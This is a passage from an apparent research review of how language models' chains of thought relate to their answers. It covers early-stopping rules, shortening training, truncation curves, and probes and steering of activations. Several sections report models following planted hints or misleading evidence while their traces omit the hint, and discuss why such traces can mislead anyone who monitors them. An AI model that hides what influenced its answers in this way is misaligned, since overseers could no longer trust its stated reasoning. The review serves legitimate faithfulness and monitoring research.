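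Wrong answers also settled early. In finished traces that ended in a wrong answer, 59% of the thinking came after the settling point on both sets, slightly less than in traces that ended correctly.

Cutting every trace at the same fraction of its length does worse than hindsight stopping. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) truncated traces from the 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled Qwen model on MATH-500. Keeping the first 75% of each trace preserved over 90% of the originally correct answers, keeping 50% preserved about three quarters, and keeping 25% preserved nearly half. This method also needs some hindsight, because a trace's full length is unknown until it ends.

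### Agreement in unfinished traces

Mo and colleagues examined live stopping in much more detail in September 2026. Their main case uses the same distilled model and test, with three traces for each of the 500 problems and a forced answer every 64 tokens. Under their rule, reasoning stops the first time three forced answers in a row agree, provided none is empty or contains a hedging word such as "wait" or "but".

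The stopping rule fired on 1,477 of the 1,500 traces and saved an average of 3,301 tokens per trace. But 50.5% of the answers it stopped on were right, compared with 90.7% when the model reasoned to the end on the same problems.

Three readings 64 tokens apart span only 128 tokens, or a few sentences, while three of Lorup's span 4,096. This difference in span probably explains much of the gap between a loss of 40 points and losses of 2 to 9, although the models and problems also differed. Mo and colleagues call the forced answers that pass their filter "certain", and one appendix describes them as having high confidence, but the formal definition only excludes hedging words. The rule therefore doesn't check how probable the answer was.

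Two of their traces show how a wrong answer can look stable. One problem gives the sine of an angle and asks for the cosine of a related one. The forced answer was 0 at the first 27 readings, almost half the trace, before the model worked out the correct value, −24/25. Another problem asks what fraction of 2 feet is 3 inches. It has no answer options, yet the forced answer was the letter D for more than two thirds of the trace, and the correct 1/8 appeared only at the last reading. The prompt requires an answer even when the model has none, and the model can give the same placeholder repeatedly.

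Two annotators labelled 134 wrong stops from an earlier exploratory run. The model had not yet converged on an answer in 57% of them, the forced answer was an artefact of the prompt's format in 19%, and the model had settled on a wrong value in only 25%. That run had a limit of 3,072 tokens and used short windows, which probably raised the share of unfinished answers.

Agreement between separately sampled traces is better evidence that an answer is correct than agreement between answers forced at successive points in one trace. A majority vote across separate traces can correct a mistake in one of them. Successive answers from one trace are based on nearly the same text, so a mistake in that text affects them all.

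Mo and colleagues also write that agreement at the end of a trace does track correctness. Of the 186 traces whose readings agreed throughout, 97.8% were right, which supports the claim. But of the 1,205 traces whose last five readings agreed, 90.4% were right, no better than the 90.7% for all traces.

### Requiring longer agreement

The obvious remedy is to wait for more matching answers before stopping. Mo and colleagues tested this on 3,420 traces from the distilled model and Qwen3-8B, using MATH-500 and two sets of competition problems. They read the model's answer every 128 tokens.

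| Matching readings required | Stops on an answer that differs from the final one | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 91.8% |
| 3 | 33.7% | 75.9% |
| 5 | 20.5% | 59.7% |
| 12 | 10.6% | 32.0% |
| 24 | 7.0% | 12.9% |
| 30 | 7.2% | 8.2% |

Waiting longer before stopping prevents most of the bad stops but also removes most of the savings. When stopping required 12 matching readings, 216 stops still gave an answer that the trace later changed. Stopping would have prevented a correction from wrong to right in 155 of these cases and a change from right to wrong in 16. In the other 45, the trace replaced one wrong answer with another. Some imbalance between corrections and new errors is expected, because these traces usually end with the right answer.

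The researchers then searched 3,520 variations of the agreement rule. They had set three targets in advance. The target with the strictest accuracy limit was to save at least 10% of tokens while losing at most one point of accuracy. No rule met any of the targets on the problems set aside for choosing a rule. Only 40 rules stayed within the one-point limit, and the best of them saved 0.2% of tokens.

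This failure is less absolute than it looks from the "0 of 3,520" result. The main average gives a set of six competition problems the same weight as 100 MATH-500 problems. When every problem counts equally, the best rule within the one-point limit saves 9.1%, just short of the target. Also, 478 rules met the strictest target on the training problems, and 364 of those met it again on the final test problems. Agreement rules can work on some sets of problems, but the search found none that worked on all three.

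### Continuing without "Wait"

In *CALM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. In a pilot with the 7-billion-parameter distilled model, the forced answer at the first agreement was right 46.0% of the time, compared with 56.4% after the full trace.

In a further experiment, the model continued after the agreement but could not use the words "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm". Blocking them removed 19.9% of the tokens after that point and left final accuracy about the same as with unrestricted reasoning. The later text therefore contained useful work, but the model could do much of it in fewer words.

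CALM applies this idea during normal use. Its hard version sets the probability of those words to zero once the answers agree. Its soft version lowers a word's score by more each time the model uses one:

penalty = −10(1 − ρᶜ)

Here *c* is the number of blocked words used since the agreement, and ρ is a setting between 0 and 1. The penalty starts at zero and approaches −10. A penalty of −10 divides the word's weight relative to other tokens by about 22,000.

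Across five tests, the soft version used 21% fewer tokens than the distilled model's full reasoning and reached 66.5% accuracy, compared with 64.6% for full reasoning. Stopping when answers agreed, following Liu and Wang's method, used 83% fewer tokens but reduced accuracy to 36.1%.

### Why some live rules succeed

Several studies report much better results from early stopping. Boppana and colleagues stopped traces when their probe's confidence was high enough and saved up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Datta and colleagues report saving 500 tokens per query with a 2% drop in accuracy, and Scalena and colleagues report saving up to 55% of tokens. The tasks, stopping signals and thresholds all differ from those in the failures, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

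Liu and Wang showed in June 2025 how the effects of early stopping depend on the task and the stopping signal. One of their methods stops reasoning once the forced answer has stayed the same for ten consecutive sentences. Another, Learn-to-Stop, trains a small network to detect from the model's activations when the answer has settled. The network is trained on labels from finished traces but has to decide while the trace is still being generated. The table shows results for the 32-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model, with the change in tokens in brackets.

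| Test | Full-trace accuracy | Ten matching answers | Learn-to-Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | 35.0% | 38.4% (−37%) | 38.0% (−48%) |
| GSM8K | 89.4% | 87.6% (−18%) | 86.8% (−33%) |
| MATH-500 | 91.0% | 55.0% (−75%) | 90.0% (−17%) |
| GPQA-Diamond | 33.3% | 14.1% (−76%) | 30.3% (−18%) |
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 13.3% (−82%) | not tested |

The abstract's claim of "little or no accuracy drop" holds for the matching rule only on the first two tests. On NaturalQuestions, stopping early improved accuracy because the model sometimes abandoned a correct answer when it kept reasoning. When asked who voiced Nala in *The Lion King*, it correctly named Moira Kelly, then rejected her and moved on to Julie Kavner. On factual questions, the model's first answer is often its best, so almost any stopping rule is safe.

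The contrast between MMLU and GPQA-Diamond in Boppana and colleagues' results fits this pattern, because DeepSeek-R1's MMLU answers were mostly in place from the start. Including tool choices may also make Datta and colleagues' average look better, since those answers almost never changed and stopping early could do little harm.

The choice of stopping signal matters even when the task stays the same. Mo and colleagues ran DEER on their traces. This method ends the reasoning at a natural break, such as before "Wait", if the model gives its trial answer a high enough probability. DEER met all three targets that the agreement rules had missed. At the most cautious of its three settings, it saved 28.2% of tokens and lost 0.3 points.

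DEER differs from the agreement rules in both where it takes readings and what it measures, so the researchers changed one at a time. Within the one-point limit, stopping on agreement saved 0.2% of tokens at the regular readings and 3.9% at natural breaks, while stopping on confidence saved 13.9% and 28.3%. Switching from agreement to confidence made more difference than changing where the readings were taken, probably because a placeholder can repeat many times without ever being very probable.

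Even a good signal depends on its threshold:

| Confidence DEER requires | Accuracy lost | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 0.3 points | 28.2% |
| 0.97 | 2.8 points | 31.9% |
| 0.95 | 5.9 points | 34.8% |
| 0.90 | 11.4 points | 42.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.995 to 0.90 saves another 14% of the tokens and lowers accuracy by 11 more points. A reported saving therefore means little without the accuracy lost at the same setting. Mo and colleagues tested Dynasor, a published agreement rule, on the 7-billion-parameter distilled model and found that it saved 77% of the tokens but lowered accuracy by 56 points. Liu and colleagues used the same model with a different mix of tests and found a 33% saving and a 7-point loss.

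### Training a model to write a shorter tail

Developers can train a model to finish sooner instead of interrupting it. Lorup had Qwen3.5-9B solve each training problem four times, then fine-tuned it on the two shortest correct attempts. About 9% of the training examples came from having the model read its four attempts and work out the answer again. Two rounds of this process produced Concise-9B.

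On 8,983 problems kept out of training, Concise-9B generated 34% fewer tokens than the original and scored 82.0%, compared with the original's 82.2%. Lorup then used the forced answers to find where the reduction came from.

| Thinking tokens per trace | Qwen3.5-9B | Concise-9B | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the settling point | 5,137 | 4,538 | 12% |
| After the settling point | 7,506 | 3,692 | 51% |

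The settled tail accounted for 86% of the tokens saved. The spacing of the readings may affect this figure, because traces with fewer than about 3,000 thinking tokens have no forced answers and count as having no tail, and Concise-9B wrote twice as many of these short traces. But when Lorup used only pairs in which both traces finished and had at least 4,096 thinking tokens, the share rose to 93%.

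Training seems to have made Concise-9B reach some answers sooner, in addition to trimming the end of its reasoning. On the hard set, Lorup forced the original model to answer at the length where Concise-9B had stopped on the same problem. The original was right on 866 problems and Concise-9B on 930. Some of this gap arises because the model answers better when it finishes naturally than when it is interrupted. Lorup used extra traces from the original model to adjust for this and still found an advantage of about 45 problems for Concise-9B.

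The shorter traces reduced accuracy on the longest problems. When traces that hit the limit could continue to 80,000 tokens, Concise-9B solved 25 fewer of the 1,276 hard problems than the original, 15 of them in competition mathematics. The method also saves less when a model's traces are already short, and it reduced Olmo-3-7B-Think's tokens by only 1 to 4%.

### Filtering traces by predicted commitment

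Parekh and Goyal (May 2026) targeted the tail of the trace more directly in *Drop the Act*. They forced an answer after every step of a model's traces and defined the commitment point as the first step at which that answer was correct. They counted every later step as "theater" and then trained a probe to recognise such steps.

The probe acted as a filter during reinforcement learning. A correct trace normally earns a reward, but here it earned nothing if its average probe score was too high:

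reward = correctness reward, if mean probe score < τ; otherwise 0

The threshold τ was 0.2 for programming problems and 0.5 for the other tasks. The probe always read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so training couldn't lower the score just by changing how the model represented the same text.

This commitment point is the first point at which the trace yields the right answer. If the trace then abandons that answer and later returns to it, the whole detour counts as theater, including the correction. A trace that never yields the right answer gets a theater score of zero, even if it repeats itself for thousands of tokens.

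Parekh and Goyal tested R1-distilled models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives the share of traces that the probe flagged with a score of at least 0.9. For ToolUse, a set of agent tasks, it gives the average share of planning blocks flagged.

| Test | Ordinary training | With the filter | Change in trace length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.6% | 0.0% | −19% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 26.7% | 7.6% | −4% |
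| ToolUse | 52.7% | 46.8% | −18% |
| MMLU-Redux | 1.6% | 0.8% | +5% |

The reported reductions range from 11 to 100%, but the 100% is a fall from three flagged traces to none out of 500 on GSM8K, and the 50% on MMLU-Redux is a fall from eight to four. The substantial reduction is on LiveCodeBench, where flagged traces fell from about 35 to 10 out of 131.

The effect on programming accuracy is unclear. The best sampled score during training rose from 30% to 37%, but the final model scored 18.3%, compared with 21.4% without the filter. The final scores differ by only four problems, which could be chance.

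Parekh and Goyal used the same probe in training and to measure the result, so they also used language-model judges that couldn't see its scores. GPT-4.1 rated 73% of the filtered model's LiveCodeBench traces as faithful, up from 49%. A second judge compared pairs of traces and found the unfiltered one more padded in only 57% of LiveCodeBench pairs. The figure was 71% on GSM8K, even though the probe had flagged almost no traces there, so the judge and the probe must be measuring partly different things.

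### Shorter traces and faithful traces

The LiveCodeBench results show that the share of theater can rise even as traces get shorter. Parekh and Goyal trained another version with a simple length penalty. Its traces were 8% shorter than after ordinary training, but the share that the probe flagged rose from 26.7% to 37.4%. Such a penalty can evidently remove useful reasoning and leave the repetition in place.

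Even a filter that removes only repetition doesn't make the rest of the trace faithful. Parekh and Goyal distinguish three questions: whether the model keeps writing after it can give the answer, whether the written steps logically support that answer, and whether those steps caused it. Their filter addresses only the first. If a model can answer a question without any reasoning and then writes ten sentences of justification, training it to write two makes the justification shorter, but it is still post-hoc.

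Liu and Wang checked by hand whether shortened reasoning still supported the answer, using GPQA-Diamond traces that had originally led to correct answers and that Learn-to-Stop had cut short. Only 3% had a correct answer that the shortened reasoning didn't support. In 64%, the model had already reached the answer and could have stopped earlier. The percentages fit a sample of 33 traces, so the 3% would be a single trace. Early stopping may leave a sound argument in place, but this check can't show whether the argument produced the answer.

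A shorter tail also changes the truncation curve without necessarily changing how the model reaches its answer. Qwen3.5-9B's average settling point is about 41% of the way through its average trace, and Concise-9B's is about 55% of the way through. If plotted against the share of the trace kept, Concise-9B's curve would tend to rise later and have a larger AOC. This would make the model look more dependent on its reasoning, even though its answers settled after slightly fewer tokens than Qwen3.5-9B's.

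People who read Concise-9B's traces do gain something, because the model states its answer sooner after settling on it. Lorup also located the point in each trace where the model first stated its final answer explicitly and didn't contradict it later. Qwen3.5-9B produced an average of about 6,300 tokens between the point where it would already give its final answer if forced to answer and the point where it stated that answer. In Concise-9B, this stretch shrank to about 3,300 tokens, which is still roughly 40% of its thinking.

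## What flat and late-rising curves show about precommitment

A truncation curve records the answers a model gives when someone interrupts its reasoning. Precommitment is the stronger claim that the answer was fixed before the reasoning began, so the reasoning would not have changed it. Inferring precommitment from a flat curve, or inferring from a late-rising curve that the reasoning produced the answer, requires assumptions that can't be tested from the curve alone.

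### From a flat curve to a fixed answer

The argument from a flat curve has four steps.

1. A forced answer shows which answer the model favours at that cut.
2. The forced answer matches the full-trace answer at every cut, starting before any reasoning.
3. The text written after the first cut therefore did not change the answer.
4. The answer was therefore fixed in advance, and the text is a rationalisation.

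Forced answers can misrepresent the model, but this is less of a concern when the curve is flat and high, because a model that handles interruption badly usually gives answers that differ from its final one, which lowers the curve. The main exception is a fixed habit, such as the smallest Pythia model's preference for one letter, which produces perfect agreement whatever the question.

The way a model is prompted for an answer can also hide how much it depends on its trace. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, a revised version of *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, replaced finished traces with an ellipsis and asked for the answer. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on a logical deduction task, this changed none of 50 correct answers. But when they told the same model to answer without reasoning, its score was 72.4%, down from 83.2% with a trace.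 At least 13% of the answers it got right with a trace were wrong without one. The ellipsis prompt still included worked examples with reasoning, which may have made the task easier.

Truncation curves usually average over a set of questions, so a curve that starts at 90% agreement with the final answer doesn't show on which questions the model already had that answer and on which it matched by luck. Even when the answers at the first and last cuts agree, the answer may have changed in between, as Datta and colleagues' answer trajectories show.

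If every forced answer to a question is the same under several wordings, it is fair to conclude that the later text did not change the answer. It may still have made the model more confident.

The weakest step is inferring that an answer was fixed in advance from the fact that it did not change. Someone adding 17 and 26 may see at a glance that the sum is 43, then work it out on paper, carrying the 1, and get 43 again. The written working changed nothing, but it would have corrected the answer if the person had forgotten the carry at first and thought of 33.

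Now suppose the person does 100 such sums, and the quick answer is right on 95 while the careful working is right on all of them. Someone who always follows the working will get all 100 right, and someone who always ignores it will get 95. On the 95 sums where the quick answer was right, both people give the same answers, and their truncation curves would be flat. Only the other five sums show whether the working could change the first answer.

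Cox and colleagues found the same difference in language models. They tested five instruction-tuned models, two from Gemma 2 and three from Qwen2.5, on four tasks with yes/no answers. For each model and task, they took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly. In one condition they removed the trace, and in the other they had GPT-5 make small edits to the trace so that it implied the opposite answer. The table gives the range across the five models.

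| Task | Answers changed when the trace was removed | Answers changed when the trace was made wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Logical deduction | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Judging statements about sport | 10–52% | 16–54% |

A typical question in the anachronism task is whether someone could have spoken into an iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. The models rarely needed a trace to answer, but a misleading one changed most of their answers. A truncation curve measures the effect of removing text, so it can't show what would have happened if the text had supported a different answer.

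This means that the models were still using the text, so if their own reasoning had turned up a fact against the initial answer, that fact could have changed it. A flat curve alone is therefore not enough evidence to call a trace a rationalisation. The answers weren't necessarily likely to change in normal use, though, since the models would seldom write such a misleading trace themselves.

### From a late-rising curve to reasoning that did the work

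When forced answers match the full-trace answer only near the end of the trace, the opposite argument is that the model didn't have the answer earlier and that the reasoning produced it.

The late jumps in the distilled models suggested two other causes for a late rise. The model may copy an answer from the last sentences of the trace, or it may answer badly when interrupted earlier. Ending the curve just before the answer first appears would test for copying. If agreement is already high at that point, copying can't explain the rise.

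Results from other tests can help rule out the possibility that a model answers poorly early on only because it was interrupted. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that QwQ-32B answers LSAT reading questions well without a trace, so interruption is unlikely to explain its 53-point gain from reasoning on the LSAT's analytical questions. The reasoning almost certainly produced many of its answers to those questions.

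Even when a trace helps to produce the answer, it may leave out a reason that mattered. Suppose a prompt includes a hint that option B is correct, when the model would otherwise have chosen D. The hint may lead the model to write down facts that favour B and omit those that favour D. Each fact makes B more probable, so the text helps to produce the answer and the curve for B rises. But someone reading the trace would not learn that the hint determined which facts were included.

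### Planting a hint in the prompt

Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested for such omissions by adding hints to CommonsenseQA and GPQA questions. One hint, placed after the question, said that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a particular option. The other hid the option in a metadata field marked as the answer. The researchers chose the hinted option at random.

They ran each question with and without the hint and kept the cases where the model changed its answer to the hinted option. GPT-4.1 then checked whether the trace acknowledged that the hint had influenced the answer. Mentioning the hint wasn't enough, so a trace that noted the metadata but gave other reasons for the choice didn't count.

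Finally, they plotted the probability of the hinted answer with the trace cut off at successive points. They expected flat curves for traces that didn't acknowledge the hint, because a hint that determines the answer should do so before the reasoning begins.

As expected, the probability of the hinted answer started high and stayed roughly stable in QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, the two RL-trained models. But the curves were also flat when the trace openly acknowledged the hint, as in QwQ-32B's results on GPQA. In those cases the trace identified an important influence on the answer, even though the text of the trace seemed to have little effect on the answer.

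In two of the distilled models, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, by contrast, the curves often rose towards the hinted answer during traces that never acknowledged the hint. The curves looked similar when the trace did acknowledge it. Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that a trace can guide a model to an answer while leaving out a major reason for that answer.

That conclusion is plausible, but the rising curves are weaker evidence for it than they look. Without a trace or a hint, both models do no better than chance on CommonsenseQA. If they also answer badly when interrupted in the hint experiment, their curves would start low even if the hint had already determined the answer.

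Chance changes in answers may also contribute. The researchers sampled the distilled models' responses with some randomness, so a model can answer the same question differently in two runs. Sometimes the new answer will match the hint by luck, especially when the hinted option, which was chosen at random, is correct. In those cases the trace is accurate in not crediting the hint, and the curve may rise because the model worked out the answer. Running a control group of questions twice without a hint would show what the curves look like when answers change by chance.

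The researchers did correct for chance changes when they scored how often each model acknowledged the hints:

faithfulness score = share of matching changes that acknowledge the hint / share of matching changes not explained by chance

Suppose 100 answers change to the hinted option, 40 of their traces acknowledge the hint, and chance would account for 20 of the changes. The score is 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.50.

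| Model | CommonsenseQA, metadata | CommonsenseQA, professor | GPQA, metadata | GPQA, professor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Llama-8B-Instruct | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-32B (RL-trained) | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| QwQ-32B (RL-trained) | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
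| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.51 |

The instruction-tuned models almost never acknowledged a hint, while the RL-trained models did so about half the time. Yet both groups had mostly flat curves on ordinary CommonsenseQA questions. The shape of the curve is therefore a very weak predictor of whether a trace will mention what influenced the answer.

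How often the traces acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. Traces from the two smaller distilled models acknowledged the professor in roughly a third to a half of cases and the metadata almost never. A single faithfulness score for a model can therefore be misleading, because its traces can disclose one influence fairly often while leaving out another.

### Four combinations of influence and faithfulness

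Whether the text influenced the answer and whether it is faithful are separate questions. If a rising curve indicates influence and acknowledging the hint indicates faithfulness, Lewis-Lim and colleagues' experiment includes examples of all four combinations.

| | Trace acknowledges the hint | Trace doesn't acknowledge the hint |
|---|---|---|
| **Rising curve** | Distilled models that credit the hint while moving towards its answer | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on CommonsenseQA |
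| **Flat curve** | QwQ-32B on GPQA | RL-trained models that follow the hint silently |

In the usual picture of rationalisation, the hint determines the answer and the trace gives other reasons for it. Only a trace that has a flat curve and does not acknowledge the hint fits this picture. A trace that has a flat curve but acknowledges the hint is closer to an honest explanation given after a decision, which is still informative even though it came too late to affect the decision.

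A rising curve from a trace that doesn't mention the hint is the most awkward case for anyone who monitors traces. Deleting or altering the text would show that the reasoning affects the answer, so a reader might trust the trace even though it leaves out the hint.

Both stand-ins are rough, because a curve can be flat even when some of the text would have mattered had it come out differently, and a trace that mentions the hint as an influence may omit others. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also knew which influence to look for, because they had planted the hint. For an ordinary question, nobody has a list of the influences that a complete trace should mention.

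### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

Cox and colleagues also looked for the answer in the models' activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the trace. For each task they used 500 questions to build a probe and another 500 to test it. The probe is the difference between two averages:

*w* = mean activation before "yes" answers − mean activation before "no" answers

The researchers predicted each answer by measuring how closely a new activation points in the direction of *w*. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen question the model answered "yes" ranks above a randomly chosen one it answered "no". Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

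| Task | Probe AUC | Average change in accuracy from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | +1.2 points |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.993–0.998 | −0.2 points |
| Judging statements about sport | 0.808–0.961 | +9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | +9.7 points |

The answer was easiest to predict on tasks where reasoning improved accuracy only a little, and hardest on logical deduction. This fits the truncation results, in which models reached their answers early mainly on questions they could already solve.

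Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct got only 67.2% of the anachronism questions right with a trace, but the probe predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.988. The probe must therefore have predicted most of the model's mistakes too, rather than just detecting the correct answer.

To test whether the model uses this information, Cox and colleagues steered it, which means adding a multiple of the probe direction to its activations as it writes:

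steered activation = original activation + α*w*

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". On questions the model had answered correctly, the researchers pushed it towards the wrong answer, raising the strength in steps of 2 up to 20. For comparison, they pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to *w*.

Steering along *w* often changed the answer, and more often than random pushes did in every model. The random pushes also changed answers, but their effect levelled off at around half of them, as would happen if a strong push left the model answering yes or no at random. The contrast was clearest in the two largest models, which random pushes affected less.

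The steered traces show two ways in which an early leaning could affect the final answer. In some traces, the model invented a fact that supported the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others, the facts were right but the conclusion didn't follow from them. In one of these, the model correctly stated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

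When a steered model invents a fact that supports its new answer, this suggests that steering worked at least partly through the reasoning text, whereas a conclusion that contradicts the text suggests that steering bypassed it. But Cox and colleagues steered the model at every token after the prompt, including those of the final answer. They acknowledge that some of the effect may therefore come from steering the answer directly, rather than from an earlier decision that carried through the trace.

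Many of the steered traces fit neither pattern. In a random sample of 200 that GPT-5-mini classified, 108 contained both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow. Another 47 had only a false premise, and 40 had only a faulty conclusion. A model that misstates the facts and draws the wrong conclusion may simply be reasoning badly because of the steering.

The results were also much weaker for GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model. The probe predicted the answer in advance with an AUC above 0.9 only on the anachronism task, and steering along the same direction did no better than random pushes on any task. The steering method may not suit this model, or its answers may depend more on what it writes.

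### Hints and defaults in the activations

A probe can also detect early that a model will switch to a hinted answer. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) tested Qwen3-8B in thinking mode and two instruction-tuned models on four multiple-choice tests. They hinted at each option of each question separately. They classed a response as "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option, "resistant" if it kept its original answer, and "aligned" if the hint named the answer it would have given anyway.

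They then trained probes only on traces that didn't mention the hint. A probe on activations from before the reasoning began predicted motivated responses about as well as GPT-5-nano detected them from the whole trace. A probe at the end of the trace did better than GPT-5-nano.

The early probe might be detecting uncertainty rather than a decision to follow the hint. A model that is unsure about a question is easier to sway, and it can be unsure before it has settled on anything. The differences between tests are compatible with this explanation. Models resisted hints most often on algebra problems and followed them more on everyday questions, which have less clear-cut answers.

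Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify the hinted option itself. The probes were accurate at the start of the trace, fell to near chance in the middle, and recovered towards the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. However, each reading used the activation of only one token, and Boppana and colleagues found that single tokens in the middle of a trace often don't carry the answer. The dip in accuracy may therefore show only that the hint wasn't stored at the tokens the probes read.

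At the end of the trace, the probes identified the hinted option more than 86% of the time in two of the models. They did so even when the model had rejected the hint, so being able to read an option from the activations doesn't mean that the model has chosen it.

A small experiment by Jo shows how hard it can be to tell a leaning from a decision. It used the car-wash question, on which Qwen3-8B nearly always wrongly recommends walking. Jo read the model's activations with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the recommendation appeared, the oracle answered "walk" for 10 of 16 responses that recommended walking and for 5 of 6 that recommended driving.

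Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that longer reasoning occasionally overrides it late. Nine of the 10 responses that recommended driving came from thinking mode, which supports this. But the oracle gave "walk" at least as often before responses that recommended driving as before those that recommended walking, so its readings didn't predict the answer. It may have been detecting the model's first association with a 100-metre trip.

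The oracle's biases complicate the comparison. On unrelated text it usually answered "drive", so its "walk" readings seem to carry some information. Its answers also depended on how the question was asked. When the activations included the actual recommendation to walk, the oracle identified it in 11 of 16 cases if asked to choose between walking and driving, but in only 2 of 16 if asked an open question. The result is preliminary, as Jo says, because it rests on one car-wash question and six correct responses.

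### Forecasts with and without reasoning

Forecasting questions have open-ended answers, so forced and free answers rarely match by chance. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, researchers at Goodfire and Eternis tested EF-32B, a forecasting model made by Eternis. An AI agent platform ran the experiments, and the researchers reviewed them. The model answered each question ten times with reasoning and ten times after an empty thinking block.

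Forced and free answers matched on 67% of the main test questions, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in two less familiar sets. The model's stated confidence was also similar with and without reasoning. The study concludes that forecasts are largely fixed before reasoning begins.

The comparison lacks a baseline for how much two batches of free answers to the same question differ. In the related 8-billion-parameter model, the share of free answers that agreed with the most common one ranged from 30% to 66%, depending on how much randomness was allowed. If EF-32B's free answers vary nearly as much, a match of 67% could be close to the highest possible, and some mismatches would not reflect any effect of reasoning.

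The questions that the model got wrong without reasoning are more informative. With reasoning, it corrected only 4% of them and gave the same wrong answer to 72%. It presumably gave a different wrong answer to the remaining 24% or so.

This result shows that reasoning rarely helped on these questions, but the model may have lacked the information it needed to correct its answers. When a forced answer was wrong, the right one was usually missing from the model's leading candidates. Reasoning can't supply the name of a court or stadium that is neither stored in the model nor given in the prompt. The result is therefore weaker evidence of precommitment than it appears, because it doesn't show that the model would have kept its answer despite a good reason to change it.

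The study also used the smaller model to test whether traces reveal what influenced a forecast. Most prompts contained news articles, which the researchers removed one at a time. Removing an article moved the stated probability by more than 5 points in 460 cases. In 107 of those (23%), the wording of the trace changed no more than it does between repeated runs.

Some of those 107 may be false alarms. Each probability was an average of only three responses, so a shift of 5 points could be random. The measure of change also compared whole traces by word and character overlap, so it could miss a change to one important sentence.

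The model acknowledged fabricated evidence much more often. When the researchers inserted a misleading article, the model adopted its claim and cited the article on 81.2% of 489 questions, and adopted the claim without mentioning the article on 2.5%. An inserted article may be easier to acknowledge because the model can cite it. In the removal test, a trace can't cite the missing article, so the only sign of its influence is a change in the rest of the argument.

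### What would establish precommitment for a single question

Suppose a model answers B to a question with four options, and a researcher wants to know whether B was fixed before the reasoning. If it was, the model should also answer B with high probability when asked to answer without reasoning, across several wordings of the request. When the researcher reorders the options, the model's answer without reasoning should still be the option with B's original content, which rules out a preference for the letter.

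Next, the researcher should have the model reason from scratch many times, because a single trace that ends in B may just happen to contain no objection. Even if all of 20 new traces end in B, the true rate of other answers could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). If all of 100 do, the rate could still be as high as about 3%.

These results would show that the model's own reasoning rarely changes the answer. To find out whether reasoning could change it, the researcher has to add a good argument for another option to the trace. This test works best on questions where B is wrong, because a model that rejects the argument when B is right may be reasoning well. If B is wrong and the model states a sound argument for C but still answers B, the argument should have changed the answer but didn't.

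The last piece of evidence is causal. The researcher would change the activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, and leave all later tokens alone. This differs from Cox and colleagues' steering, which continued through the answer. It would need two versions:

- **Original trace kept:** If the answer changes although the text is the same, the early state affects the answer without going through the written reasoning.
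- **New trace written:** If the answer changes only when the model writes a new trace, the early state works through the text, so the text helps to determine the answer.

If an answer passes the earlier tests and also changes while the original trace stays in place, that would be strong evidence of precommitment. The trace could still be faithful, since the model might accurately describe its early reasons.

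Precommitment is much easier to rule out. One fresh trace in which the model reasons to a different answer is enough, however flat the original curve was. By this standard, even Qwen3-8B's advice to walk to the car wash was a strong default that reasoning could overturn, because 9 of its 105 responses in thinking mode recommended driving.
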